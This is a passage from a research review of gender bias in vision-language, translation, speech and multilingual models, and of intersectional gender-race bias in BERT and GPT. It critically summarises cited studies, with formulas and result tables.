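It is also unclear whether the scores improved. The team counts a positive change as a reduction in bias, but defines the change as the score after minus the score before. By that formula, a positive change means the model agreed with the wrong gender more often.

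For the last vision layer, the score changed by 0.161 whether the team multiplied the weights by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and they suspect that the intervention never reached that layer. If so, something else in the procedure changed the score, and it could also account for most of the change in the other vision layers.

### Changing the picture instead of the question

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, reached the opposite conclusion about where bias comes from. They studied GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures from a list of names such as "teddy_bear . handbag . fork". They measured how often GLIP reports an object that isn't there, and whether this depends on the gender of the person in the picture:

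bias = sum over objects of |false alarm rate with men − false alarm rate with women|

The model tended to falsely detect pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men. On MS COCO, the larger of two photo collections, the bias was 1.434. Random splits of pictures of the same gender gave 0.278 and 0.359, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

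The team then removed gender from one input at a time. Masking the person's pixels cut the bias by 32.6%, and replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text cut it by 15.5%. On the smaller collection, PASCAL-Sentence, the cuts were 13.0% and 5.6%. Blurring gender inside the model on MS COCO also reduced bias more in the image encoder (22.0%) than in the text encoder (7.8%).

This design makes the image encoder's contribution look larger, much as the yes-or-no questions do for the language layers. A list of object names contains very little gender information to remove, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the simple text probably influenced the result. Masking a person also removes their clothes, posture and anything they are holding, all of which could affect false alarms. GLIP also detects objects rather than writing answers, so its text encoder does a different job from the language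 model in LLaVA.

Yasser and colleagues' study of attention heads in CLIP gives more specific evidence that an image encoder can contribute to bias. Bias fell slightly when they neutralised four of the 384 heads, but not when they neutralised random heads from the same layers. One head in the last layer accounted for most of the change among doctors. With that head neutralised, CLIP recognised 26.3% of the female doctors, up from 13.4%.

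Neutralising all four heads also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 points, because the same heads helped CLIP label people as nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias rather than correct it. They chose the thresholds for selecting heads partly by how much the bias fell. The random heads were not tuned in this way, so the comparison somewhat favours the selected heads. The study also does not include a language model, so it could not examine one as a competing source of bias.

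In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) compared the vision and text sides of the same models. They trained one side on counter-stereotypical examples while keeping the other frozen, then measured the gap in accuracy between women and men when the model matched pronouns to pictures of workers. The figures below are for the harder pictures, which show two people.

| Part trained | Gender gap in CLIP | Gender gap in PaliGemma 2 |
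|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Text side | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Vision side | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Training the vision side worked better in CLIP, while training the text side worked better in PaliGemma 2. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that size matters, because PaliGemma 2 has about 2.5 billion parameters on the text side and 0.5 billion on the vision side. If so, the larger part would be the better place for a correction but not necessarily the source of the bias, since a language model could learn to compensate for a biased image encoder. Some of the improvement is also misleading. On pictures of one person, training PaliGemma 2's vision side cut the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, but average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

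### Seeing correctly and answering wrongly

A model can also recognise what is in a picture and still give the answer that the text suggests. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete captions such as "Some women are playing … on the beach" for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They then looked at cases where a model kept the wrong word it had guessed from the text alone. Gemma 3 4B confirmed that the right object or activity was in the picture in 92.9% of these cases, but rejected the misleading alternative, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16.1%.

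The activation-replacement study is not about gender bias, but it shows why a model can answer wrongly even when its image encoder carries the correct signal. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to gender. Zhipeng Zhao led both studies, with partly different teams. The *ViD* method strengthens attention from the text to the image, on the assumption that the language model's priors are the main source of bias. On MS COCO, this raised LLaVA's score for describing people's gender from 0.67 to nearly 1, the ideal. The result suggests that LLaVA had been underusing visual evidence, but it does not show where the stereotype came from, because stronger attention to the image would help correct a wrong guess from any source.

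Images can also worsen bias. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, converted questions from BBQ, the text-only bias test, into images that show the people concerned. Fairness scores fell by 0.291 on average, though the drop varied by model family. This average covers seven kinds of social bias, so the effect for gender alone may differ.

### Fine-tuning and examples can change the bias

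Even correctly locating gender bias in a pretrained model might not predict how the model behaves after further training. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, examined this in three older model families, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP. They masked gendered words in captions and checked whether LXMERT's and ALBEF's predictions exaggerated the links between gender and common nouns in the data. They also pretrained models for one more round on captions that replaced words such as "woman" with "person", then fine-tuned them for tasks such as answering questions about images.

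The neutral captions brought LXMERT's links between gender and nouns closer to those in the data, but had no consistent effect on bias after fine-tuning. On one question-answering test, bias amplification fell in ALBEF and rose in BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias before fine-tuning is independent of bias after it. They tested few models, mostly with single training runs, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that one does not reliably predict the other. The extra training did narrow the performance gaps between groups in most models on another question-answering test and in image search.

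The bias can also change without any training. Users often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six models up to eight captioned example pictures showing only men, only women or a mixture. The models then described a new picture or chose between "his" and "her" to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and".

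Male-only examples generally pushed the answers towards male and female-only examples towards female. The shift was largest for pronouns. Without examples, MiniCPM-o's error rate on one set of pictures was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight female examples, it was 27.2 percentage points higher for men. On pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after male-only examples and for 9.7% after female-only ones.

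The effect on captions was much smaller. Phi-3.5-Vision got the gender of 2.25% of the women wrong after male examples and 0.79% after female ones. Qwen3-VL showed no such pattern. In question answering, which Xiang and colleagues tested on three models, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. They infer that the examples matter only when the answer contains gendered words.

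Copying could explain much of this. If eight examples in a row contain "his", a model that continues the pattern will write "his" for the next picture, regardless of which gender it associates with doctors. The answers to general questions about a picture contain no such word to copy. The examples also pair a picture of a man with text that describes him as a man, so the experiment does not show whether the image or the text causes the shift. The team replaced the example photographs with synthetic images made from the same captions. This reduced the gender gap in most of the models, usually by less than half a percentage point, but the synthetic images still showed people of the same gender as the photographs.

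### Is there one place where a multimodal model encodes gender?

Gender information cannot be confined to one component of a vision-language model. To tell whether a photograph shows a female doctor, the model must get the person's appearance from the image encoder and the word "female" from the question, then combine them in the language model. Researchers will therefore find a difference in the language layers when they change the question, and can also find one in the image encoder when they change the picture.

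The evidence so far does not support a single source for gender associations. CLIP has biased heads in its image encoder, and language models associate nurses with women without any image input. The opposite results for CLIP and PaliGemma 2 suggest that how much the image and language components each contribute varies between models. A claim about where a multimodal model encodes gender therefore needs to specify the model, the task, and whether the gender comes from the picture or the text.

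A fairer comparison would vary both the picture and the question in the same model. Researchers could take matched pictures of women and men in the same job, pair each with both versions of the question, and replace activations once across pictures and once across questions. Repeating this for nurses and firefighters would show which layers respond differently to the same mismatch depending on the job, and that difference would reflect a stereotype rather than just the recognition of gender.

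## Gender across languages: translation, speech and multilingual tests

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English, which marks a person's gender on only a few words. In Spanish or French, many words for occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, and articles and adjectives must match them. A probe may therefore detect grammatical gender instead of the social association the researcher is looking for.

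### Grammatical gender and social gender

A sentence about a female nurse can state her gender once in English, three times in Spanish and not at all in Turkish:

| Language | Sentence | Words that state the nurse's gender |
|---|---|---|
| English | The nurse said that she was tired | she |
| Spanish | La enfermera dijo que estaba cansada | la, enfermera, cansada |
| Turkish | Hemşire yorgun olduğunu söyledi | none |

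For a male nurse, the Spanish sentence becomes "El enfermero dijo que estaba cansado". The Turkish sentence stays the same because Turkish has no grammatical gender and its pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she".

If a probe detects a female signal at "nurse" in an English decoder, the signal must come from the model's association of nursing with women. In a Spanish decoder, the signal at "enfermera" can come from the article or the noun's ending, so a probe would detect it even if the model did not make that association. In Turkish, a female signal anywhere in the sentence is an association, but it is harder to tell whether the association affects the model's output, because Turkish pronouns do not mark gender and a text can go on for pages without revealing the assumption.

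Nouns for objects have grammatical gender too. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine, while "persona" (person) is feminine even when the person is a man. A gender direction computed from Spanish words might therefore partly separate words like "mesa" from words like "libro". Researchers have begun to estimate directions for grammatical gender, for example in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026).

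Neutral prompts are possible in Spanish, but only for some occupations. "Trabaja como dentista" ("works as a dentist") doesn't indicate gender, because Spanish can leave out the pronoun and "dentista" is the same for men and women. The same pattern works for electricians ("electricista") but not for nurses ("enfermero" or "enfermera"), so a Spanish version of the Llama fine-tuning experiment would lose one of its clearest examples.

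### Do decoders translate gender better than encoder-decoders?

Translating from English into Italian often requires choosing a gender that English marks only with pronouns. Many translation systems are encoder-decoders. The encoder processes the source sentence with attention in both directions, and the decoder writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. Newer systems often use only a decoder, which treats the source and the translation as one sequence.

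In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter decoders on English-to-Italian translation. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on monolingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct adds instruction tuning on translation tasks. They compared the decoders with their own earlier results for three encoder-decoders.

The sentences come from WinoMT, a set of 3,888 built from WinoGender and WinoBias. Each contains a pronoun that settles the gender of a worker, such as a librarian who must become "la bibliotecaria" if the pronoun is "she". Besides ordinary accuracy, Manna and colleagues counted how often a model translated both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence correctly, which a model that ignores the pronoun cannot do. They also replaced the pronouns with "they" and measured the model's default gender, which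 they call prior bias:

prior bias = masculine translations / (masculine + feminine translations)

All figures in the table are percentages except the stereotype gap, which is in percentage points. The gap is accuracy on stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on counter-stereotypical ones, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | All sentences | Male workers | Female workers | Stereotype gap | Both versions correct | Prior bias |
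|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (decoder) | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase (decoder) | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct (decoder) | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 26.2 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| OPUS-MT (encoder-decoder) | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 6.1 | not measured |
| NLLB-200 (encoder-decoder) | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 27.6 | 30.2 | not measured |
| mBART (encoder-decoder) | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 22.6 | 38.5 | not measured |

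Manna and colleagues conclude that decoders do not generally beat encoder-decoders on gender. TowerInstruct did best on female workers, but mBART was ahead overall and on pairs. Llama 2 and TowerBase hardly improve on the 47% that a system would score on all sentences if it translated every worker as male. The comparison does not isolate architecture, because the models also differ in size and training data, and the differences within each group are larger than those between the groups.

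Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy on female workers and cut prior bias by about 10 points, but it lowered accuracy on male workers by 5.5 points. The stereotype gap stayed about as large as in Llama 2. The tuning seems to have weakened the model's default to masculine forms but not its association of particular jobs with a gender. OLMo 3 showed a similar pattern in its life stories.

A prior bias of 50% is not clearly ideal for Italian, which traditionally uses the masculine for people of unknown gender. A masculine translation of a sentence with "they" may reflect that convention rather than an assumption that the person is a man. The team did not measure prior bias in the encoder-decoders, so it is unknown whether decoders have a stronger default.

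The team also measured attention from the translated job title back to the pronoun "she". In one head of layer 15, this attention rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. TowerBase translated gender no better than Llama 2 despite the higher attention. The measurement covers only sentence pairs that the models got right, so it does not show what went wrong in the others.

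### Shared and separate encoders in 2020

In an earlier study, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) compared two systems trained on the same parliamentary debates in English, German, Spanish and French. One system had a single encoder and decoder for all languages, and the other had a separate encoder and decoder for each. The team then trained both again with Russian added.

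| English to | Shared → separate, without Russian | Shared → separate, with Russian |
|---|---|---|
| German | 53.9 → 56.3 | 51.7 → 65.5 |
| Spanish | 51.7 → 54.2 | 44.8 → 57.9 |
| French | 45.6 → 45.8 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Russian | | 35.4 → 32.1 |

The figures are WinoMT accuracy in percent. Separate encoders were more accurate in every case except Russian, though their advantage was small until the team added Russian. Oddly, adding Russian raised the separate system's accuracy in German by nine points, although the German training data stayed the same. If the team trained each system only once, some of the differences may be due to chance.

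Costa-jussà and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the worker's gender from the encoder's vectors at "the" and at the job title. The separate encoders contained more gender information at both words. The system that used them also translated more accurately, because correct translation requires carrying the gender from the pronoun to the job title. But it did not show weaker stereotypes. With Russian included, the stereotype gap in Spanish was 21.5 points for the separate system and 6.8 for the shared one. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the shared system's low accuracy on both kinds of sentence.

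### The speaker's gender in speech translation

When someone says "I was born in Rome", the speaker's voice is the only clue to whether the French translation should use "né" or "née". *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether translation models keep this clue. It compares a conventional encoder-decoder, trained only on speech translation, with two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. The newer systems connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, a small network that shortens the sequence of speech vectors and fits it to the text model.

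A recording produces many hidden states, and the speaker's gender may be clearer in some than in others. Fucci and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns where to look. For the hidden states X, it computes

o = softmax(q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d) XW_V

where the vector q and the matrices W_K and W_V are learned and d is the vector length. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so o is a weighted average of transformed hidden states. A linear classifier then predicts the speaker's pronoun, "she" or "he", from o. On three sets of hidden states, this probe averaged 85.8, compared with 76.2 for a probe on the plain average.

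The table gives averages over translation into Spanish, French and Italian. The probe scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and guessing would give about 50. The last two columns give the percentage of words about the speaker that had the correct gender.

| Model | Probe before adapter | Probe on input to decoder | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | no adapter | 94.6 | 78.5 | 92.3 |
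| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7 | 74.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3 | 90.3 |

The adapters removed much of the information about the speaker's gender, and the systems that lost it used masculine forms for many more women. The same type of probe worked well before ZeroSwot's adapter and poorly after it, so a powerful probe alone doesn't explain the high scores. Across models and languages, the probe score accounted for 99% of the variation in gender accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only three models, which differ in much more than their adapters.

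Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how the same encoder-decoder uses the speaker's voice. When they replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the decoder had no information about the audio, it strongly preferred masculine forms. With the audio, it often overrode that preference. Masculine forms made up about 70% of the relevant words in the training data, but 86% to 92% of the feminine words the model produced were less common there than their masculine counterparts, so it was not simply copying the more frequent form of each word.

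The team then masked the parts of the sound spectrum that mattered most for each choice. Masking at most 20% of these parts reversed the gender the model chose in 37% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the model relied heavily on the sound of first-person pronouns such as "I", and vocal tract resonances mattered more than pitch.

Conti and colleagues also tested encoder-decoders with a different kind of encoder, a Conformer, trained on the same data. These models did not use adapters, yet they still got only 39% to 50% of the feminine words right. An encoder-decoder design is evidently not enough to preserve a speaker's gender in translation.

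Fucci and colleagues warn that relying more on the speaker's voice can misgender transgender people, children and people with voice disorders, and they do not recommend it as a general solution.

### Tests for masked-word models

Many of the early tests beyond English used encoders. Kaneko and colleagues (2022) developed the Multilingual Bias Evaluation, which *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram, 2023) describes and reuses. It takes sentences with male and female words from translated texts in eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and counts how often a model gives the male sentence a higher likelihood. A score of 50% counts as unbiased. Like the pronoun totals in the Ettin experiment, this measures a general preference for one gender rather than stereotypes.

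Vashishtha and colleagues wrote a test for six Indian languages that inserts a male or female first name into sentences such as "{name} likes to …" and checks whether the model's predictions for the blank differ by gender. In Hindi, the verb has to agree with the person's gender, so the team needed two versions of some sentences, and differences between the predictions might partly reflect the verb. But Bengali, which has no grammatical gender, scored higher (0.94 out of 1) than Hindi (0.83) in the multilingual encoder XLM-R, so grammar cannot be the main reason for high scores.

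*Bias Beyond English* (2025) finds stronger gender bias in Russian than in Thai or Indonesian and suggests that Russian grammar reinforces it, since even past-tense verbs show the speaker's or subject's gender. Alternatively, such grammar may give a test more places to detect gender. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing stereotypical with counter-stereotypical sentences in the same language.

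*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) adapted 1,463 of the English sentence pairs into Dutch, 262 of them about gender. On the gender pairs, three models tested in Dutch scored 52% to 53%, compared with 60% for BERT in English and 48% and 59% for two French models. With 262 pairs, chance can move a score by about six points, so the Dutch results are compatible with no bias. The paper also tested two decoders, but by asking them which sentence was more likely, so their scores are not comparable with the encoders'. None of these tests examined individual layers.

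### Tests for decoders in up to 30 languages

*EuroGEST*, by Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), is the widest test of gender stereotypes in decoders. It covers English and 29 other European languages, with sentences for 16 stereotypes such as "women are empathetic" and "men are leaders". The team machine-translated first-person English sentences and sorted them by whether the translation reveals the speaker's gender. In Italian, "I gave up easily" reveals it because a man says "mi sono arreso" and a woman says "mi sono arresa", while "I started my own company when I was 18" is neutral. The team ended neutral sentences with phrases such as "he said" or "she said". Some languages, including Turkish, needed "the man said" or "the woman said" instead.

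For each pair, the test compares how probable the model finds the masculine and the feminine version:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_masc − ℓ_fem))

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token, and r is above 0.5 if the model prefers the masculine version. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its description of the score.) The stereotype rate is then

g = average r for masculine stereotypes / average r for feminine stereotypes

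This design largely controls for grammar. If a model prefers masculine forms in Spanish only because they are more common, and r averages 0.60 for both kinds of sentence, then g is 1, which means no stereotyping. If r averages 0.63 for sentences on topics such as leadership but 0.57 for those on topics such as empathy, g is 1.11. Grammar cannot easily explain this difference, because it is the same in both groups.

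Across 24 decoders, Rowe and colleagues found that the models most strongly linked women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being strong, tough, professional leaders. In every model family, larger models stereotyped more. In the Ettin decoders, by contrast, the preference for male pronouns weakened with size up to 400 million parameters. These findings are compatible because a model can become less likely to default to "he" while learning more precisely which traits people associate with each gender. Instruction tuning did not consistently reduce the stereotypes and sometimes strengthened them.

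Comparing g between languages is riskier, because word order affects a decoder's sentence scores. The gendered word comes near the end when "he said" is added, but "arresa" comes early in the Italian "mi sono arresa facilmente". Translated tests may also miss stereotypes specific to a country.

SHADES, which Mitchell and colleagues released in 2025, relies on people instead. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes it as 304 stereotypes in 16 languages, each annotated for where it is familiar. Comparing groups is difficult even with careful translations. In "Working women can't be good mothers", changing "women" to "men" also requires changing "mothers" to "fathers". After removing such sentences and those with an unsuitable word order, *The Missing Minimal Pair* kept 194 stereotypes in English, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese.

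*StereoTales* (2026) examines open-ended stories in ten languages from 23 models, including leading commercial ones. It covers 19 personal traits, only one of which is gender. All 247 human raters were from the United Kingdom, so their judgements may not reflect how readers of the other languages would see the stories. These decoder tests score sentences or analyse generated text, but do not locate gender in the models' hidden states.

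### Do languages share the same gender components?

Two recent studies examined the inside of multilingual decoders. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted a method that Liu and colleagues had used on encoders such as RoBERTa. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and OLMo-3-7B sentences with a blank, such as "… are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". A neuron's contribution is

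contribution = (w / m) Σₖ ∂[P(more biased word) − P(less biased word)] / ∂w

where w is the neuron's activation. The method raises the activation from 0 to its actual value in m steps and adds up how the gap between the two words responds.

In Llama, most of the neurons with large contributions were in the last two of 32 layers. This matches what Liu and colleagues found in RoBERTa, so the pattern carries over from encoder to decoder. However, it may reflect the method more than where stereotypes are stored, since neurons near the output have the most direct influence on which word comes next.

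Gamboa and colleagues then selected the top 500 neurons for each of four languages and counted how many each pair of languages shared. In Llama, English and Chinese shared 30.6%, and Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. The lowest overlap was 6.6%, for Chinese and Filipino in OLMo. They conclude that the neurons are largely distinct across languages and that languages with more training data share more. But even the low figures are far above chance. Llama has more than 400,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share about 0.1%.

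The languages also require different output words, so a neuron that makes "women" more likely may not do the same for the Chinese word, even if the model uses the same association for both languages in its earlier layers. The Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those in the other languages covered seven kinds of bias. This difference could lower the overlap with Filipino regardless of how much Filipino text the models had seen.

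Switching off the selected neurons cut Llama's bias score on BBQ questions in the four languages from 0.47 to 0.07. It also lowered the model's score on general knowledge tests from 53% to 43%. A model that guesses at random between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers gets a bias score of 0, so some of the drop in bias score may be due to damage to the model's general ability to answer questions.

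In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. They trained probes to distinguish texts ending in a correct answer from texts ending in a stereotyped one. The probes did best around the middle of the network in Llama and somewhat later in the others, then got worse towards the output. In BERT, probes improved up to the last layer, but those probes predicted a person's gender.

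The team also estimated how much each layer influences the answer. For a model run that should give the right answer and one that should give the stereotyped answer, the estimate is

influence of a layer ≈ ∇m · (h_right − h_stereotyped)

where h is the layer's hidden state, m is the model's preference for the correct answer, and the gradient ∇m gives the effect of small changes in h. Influence peaked in the last layer of all three models, as one would expect of the layer closest to the output.

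Tumurchuluun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out whether languages share components. These separate networks break a hidden state into a large set of features, only some of which are active at a time. The team removed one feature at a time, measured the change in bias on SHADES in English, Spanish and Dutch, and counted a feature as language-independent if the change varied little between languages. Only 6% to 18% of the features qualified. In Llama alone, the share was 18% with one autoencoder and 7% with another, so it depends heavily on which autoencoder is used.

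Many of the features selected for gender responded to pronouns, words such as "women" and "men", or family roles such as "mother", so they appear to represent gender information rather than stereotypes. Both studies also pool gender with other biases in their main language comparisons. Neither study shows how much of a model's gender associations are shared across its languages.

### Images and spoken prompts

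A multilingual image model can pick up associations from its text encoder as well as from pictures. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Spanish, Turkish and Finnish. To measure gender and race bias, they compared the final vectors of portraits with those of descriptions such as "photo of a trustworthy person". They did not examine individual layers. They conclude that all three versions have more gender bias than English-only CLIP, and that one carries English stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. The paper's text and tables give different values for some scores, so these conclusions need checking.

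Grammatical gender may also directly influence generated images. The French word "sentinelle" (sentry) is feminine even when the sentry is a man. If an image generator draws more women for it than for the English word, grammatical gender has affected the gender of the people depicted. *Beyond Content* (2025) tests text-to-image models on words whose grammatical gender differs from the expected gender, and reports that the effects vary by language and model. It examines the images, not the models' hidden states.

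*RedVox* (2026) builds speech tests in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian from 181 SHADES stereotypes. The English set uses all of them, and the sets in the other languages use about half. It tests how models respond to spoken stereotypes, which is a different problem from translating a speaker's gender.

### Does debiasing carry over to other languages?

Debiasing in English helps only a little in other languages, at least in encoders. Vashishtha and colleagues trained XLM-R and IndicBERT, an encoder for Indian languages, on CDA text. Swapping single words can make Hindi sentences ungrammatical, so they swapped gendered words in English and translated the results. The table gives the average bias score over six Indian languages, and a score of 0 means no bias.

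| CDA text | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The tested language only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Training on all six languages together worked best, though it also used more text than training on any one of them. In English, English CDA cut XLM-R's score from 0.78 to 0.61. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) also found that debiasing in several languages reduced gender bias more than debiasing in one, in both XLM-R and a multilingual BERT.

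Decoders seem to have a similar problem. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* that earlier attempts to debias hidden states directly had limited effect across languages. They trained a network on translated TED talks to map the hidden states of Aya Expanse, a multilingual decoder, to a space where sentences with the same meaning lie close together. Debiasing in that space transferred better between English, French, German and Dutch.

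In languages with grammatical gender, debiasing must also leave the grammar intact. *Dual Debiasing* tries to erase stereotypes from a decoder's weights while keeping factual gender, and extends this to translation into languages such as German and Czech. To measure both in English, it fits

P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

where x_s rates how stereotypically male a word is and x_f whether it is male by definition, like "king". In Llama 3 8B, the weight of stereotypes, a_s, fell from 0.262 to 0.140, but the weight of factual gender, a_f, also fell, from 0.333 to 0.209. An older version of the method reduced them to 0.069 and 0.090. A comparable loss of factual gender would do more harm in Czech.

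### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies measured compression layer by layer in a decoder for a language other than English, so the main finding on BERT has no direct counterpart in Spanish or Turkish. There is also no multilingual equivalent of the Ettin pairs to separate the effect of architecture from that of training data. Turkish or Finnish would suit such a comparison well because their occupation words do not mark a gender that a probe could simply detect.

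Translation studies have not yet measured prior bias in encoder-decoders or in languages other than Italian. The speech studies covered translation from English into three Romance languages and did not probe the newer systems that connect speech to a large decoder. The multilingual image studies tested CLIP and image generators, but not the layers of vision-language models that generate answers. Repeating the experiment on faceless workers with questions in Turkish and Spanish would show whether the female associations also fade when the language changes.

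## Gender combined with race, and gender beyond two categories

Most of the tests so far compare all women with all men. That comparison averages over people who differ in race, age and much else, so it can miss a bias that affects only Black women or only Black men. It also leaves out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

### When averages hide a bias

Suppose a model screens equal numbers of applicants from four groups and selects them at these invented rates:

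| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Women and men do equally well overall, and so do Black and white applicants. But white women trail white men by 20 points, and Black men trail Black women by 20 points. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, which checks whether a group's selection rate falls below 80% of the majority group's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes such a shortfall as a first sign of discrimination. This model would pass an audit that checked gender and race separately but fail one that compared white women with white men, because the women's selection rate of 40% is only 67% of the men's 60%.

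*HInter* (2025) presents a method for automatically finding intersectional biases. It calls such a bias "hidden" when tests of one attribute at a time miss it, and gives examples from GPT-3.5's judgements of film reviews.

The size of the intersectional bias is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

The interaction here is (60 − 40) − (40 − 60), or 40 points. If the rates were 60% for white men, 50% for white women and Black men, and 40% for Black women, Black women would fare worst but the interaction would be zero, because their disadvantage relative to white men would be the sum of a 10-point gender gap and a 10-point race gap. That may be just as unfair, but an auditor could predict it from the separate gaps.

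Interactions between gender and race are hard to detect. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gender gap, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as much data.

The same test works for hidden states. A researcher averages the hidden states at the names in each group and subtracts:

d_Black = average(Black women) − average(Black men)

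d_white = average(white women) − average(white men)

If a model represents gender in the same way for both groups, the two vectors are equal. If they point the same way but differ in length, the model represents gender more strongly for one group. If they point in different directions, a gender direction computed from one group fits the other less well.

### Black women in BERT and GPT

The first tests used names and stereotypes. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SEAT, the association test that several studies above used. One of the paper's tests examined the "angry Black woman" stereotype by measuring whether names common among Black women lie closer to words for anger and loudness, and further from words for the opposite traits, than names common among white women do.

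Three older models showed the association clearly, with effect sizes of 0.62 to 1.57. BERT-large and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, showed no significant association. BERT-large scored −0.32 for names on their own and −0.17 for names in short sentences, while GPT scored 0.08 and −0.07.

The null results are weak evidence. With single words, the method also failed to detect that BERT links pleasant words more with flowers than with insects, an association nobody disputes. It did detect that link in sentences, so the null result for sentences is somewhat more informative. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that a model has none. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because the test includes no men. A model that linked all Black people with anger would get a high score even if it treated Black women and Black men the same.

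Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the short template sentences with real ones. They collected Reddit comments containing the names and stereotype words, drew 10,000 random combinations of contexts, and averaged the effect sizes. The stereotype words came from a survey in which people described different groups. Some are "emergent", meaning they are associated with Black women, for example, but not with Black people or women in general.

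In the table, a positive value means the model's associations follow the stereotype or, in the first two rows, the harmless expectation. Values above 0.8 count as large.

| Comparison | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| Black women and white men, all stereotype words | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
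| Black women and white men, emergent words | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women and white men, all stereotype words | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mexican American women and white men, emergent words | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

BERT, an encoder, has medium to large associations throughout, while the decoders GPT and GPT-2 have small or inconsistent ones. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence, because in that model the method barely detects the expected association for flowers and finds the reverse of the expected one for instruments. GPT is a better comparison because it passes both checks and still shows almost no intersectional stereotypes.

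Even so, the measurement may make the decoders look less biased than they are. Guo and Caliskan take word vectors from the top layer, where a decoder's hidden state may represent the next word more than the name itself. They suggest that models whose word vectors depend more on context have weaker general associations.

Every comparison sets women of colour against white men, so a high score could simply be the sum of a race bias and a gender bias. The emergent words should rule this out, but Guo and Caliskan's method identifies them in static word vectors, not in BERT. A word that is specific to Black women in those vectors might be associated with Black people in general in BERT.

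Lepori (2020) argues in *Unequal Representations* that stereotypes are only a proxy for how a model represents a group, since a model could represent Black women differently without having learned any particular stereotype about them. Lepori tested the representations directly and found that both static vectors and BERT represent Black women as less feminine than white women and less Black than Black men.

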